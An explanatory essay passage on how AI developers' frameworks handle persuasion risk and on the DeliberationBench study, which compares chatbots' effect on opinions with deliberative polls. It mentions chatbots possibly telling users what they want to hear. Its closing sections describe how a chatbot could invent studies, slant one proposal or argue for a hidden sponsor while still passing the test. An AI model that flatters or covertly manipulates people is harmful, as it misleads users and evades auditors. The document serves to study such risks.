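OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its usage policies and its investigations of misuse. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be sudden or impossible to remedy.

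This approach has some merit, because a persuasive model does no damage until someone uses it to reach an audience, and OpenAI's investigators have exposed many operations that tried to do so. But the definition has the same omission as Article 5, since it covers only injuries and financial losses. A gradual shift in what millions of people believe would not qualify, however large. Usage policies also offer no protection against the company that writes them, and investigations of misuse cannot show the public how persuasive a model is, as testing before release does.

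Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The threshold is not numerical, and its wording leaves unclear whether the shifts measured in experiments are "substantial", or whether swaying an election counts as severe harm if nobody gets hurt. Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2024 framework because it thought the ability was not yet understood well enough to justify commitments.

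### A test for acceptable influence

A limit on how much a model may change people's opinions would be a poor safety rule, because it would also penalise a chatbot that talks people out of a false belief. A better rule would need a standard for good influence that does not depend on which side a person supports.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and give their opinions again. The researchers argue that people with opposed politics can accept this as a fair way to change minds without first agreeing on which opinions people should end up with.

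The study used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, none of which had been told to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned subject, and the rest talked about travel.

For each proposal *i*, let *a*ᵢ be the average change in opinion after talking with a chatbot, and *b*ᵢ the average change in the earlier poll. The test is whether the two rise and fall together, which a correlation measures:

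*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*) / √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*)²)

Here *ā* and *b̄* are the averages across all proposals. A value near 1 means the chatbots moved opinion most where deliberation did, and in the same direction.

The correlation was positive for the proposals about chatbots and for those about American politics, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. There was no sign of a link among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some of them much more than others.

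Polarisation was the exception. The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while the chatbots barely changed it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, unlike a room of people with other views, but did not test this.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefings, so no poll is free of bias. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. All the participants were American. A chatbot could also use information that the polled citizens lacked, and then score badly for a correct answer. For these reasons, the researchers don't want developers to train models to score highly.

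The test has more serious gaps as a defence against deliberate manipulation. It compares the opinions people end up with, not how they reached them. If deliberation raised support for a carbon target, a chatbot that invented studies in favour of the target would score as well as one that cited real ones. The size of the effect doesn't change the score either, because tripling every *a*ᵢ leaves *r* unchanged. A company could also slant its chatbot on one of the 65 proposals and barely change the correlation.

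Auditors could fix some of these problems by looking at each proposal separately, as the researchers recommend for large disagreements, and focusing on those where the chatbot's influence would benefit its maker. They could also check the conversations for false claims and manipulative tactics, as Akbulut and colleagues did at Google DeepMind. Neither check would reveal a hidden sponsor if the chatbot argued honestly for a position that deliberation also favours. To find the sponsor, someone would have to see the chatbot's instructions or the company's accounts.
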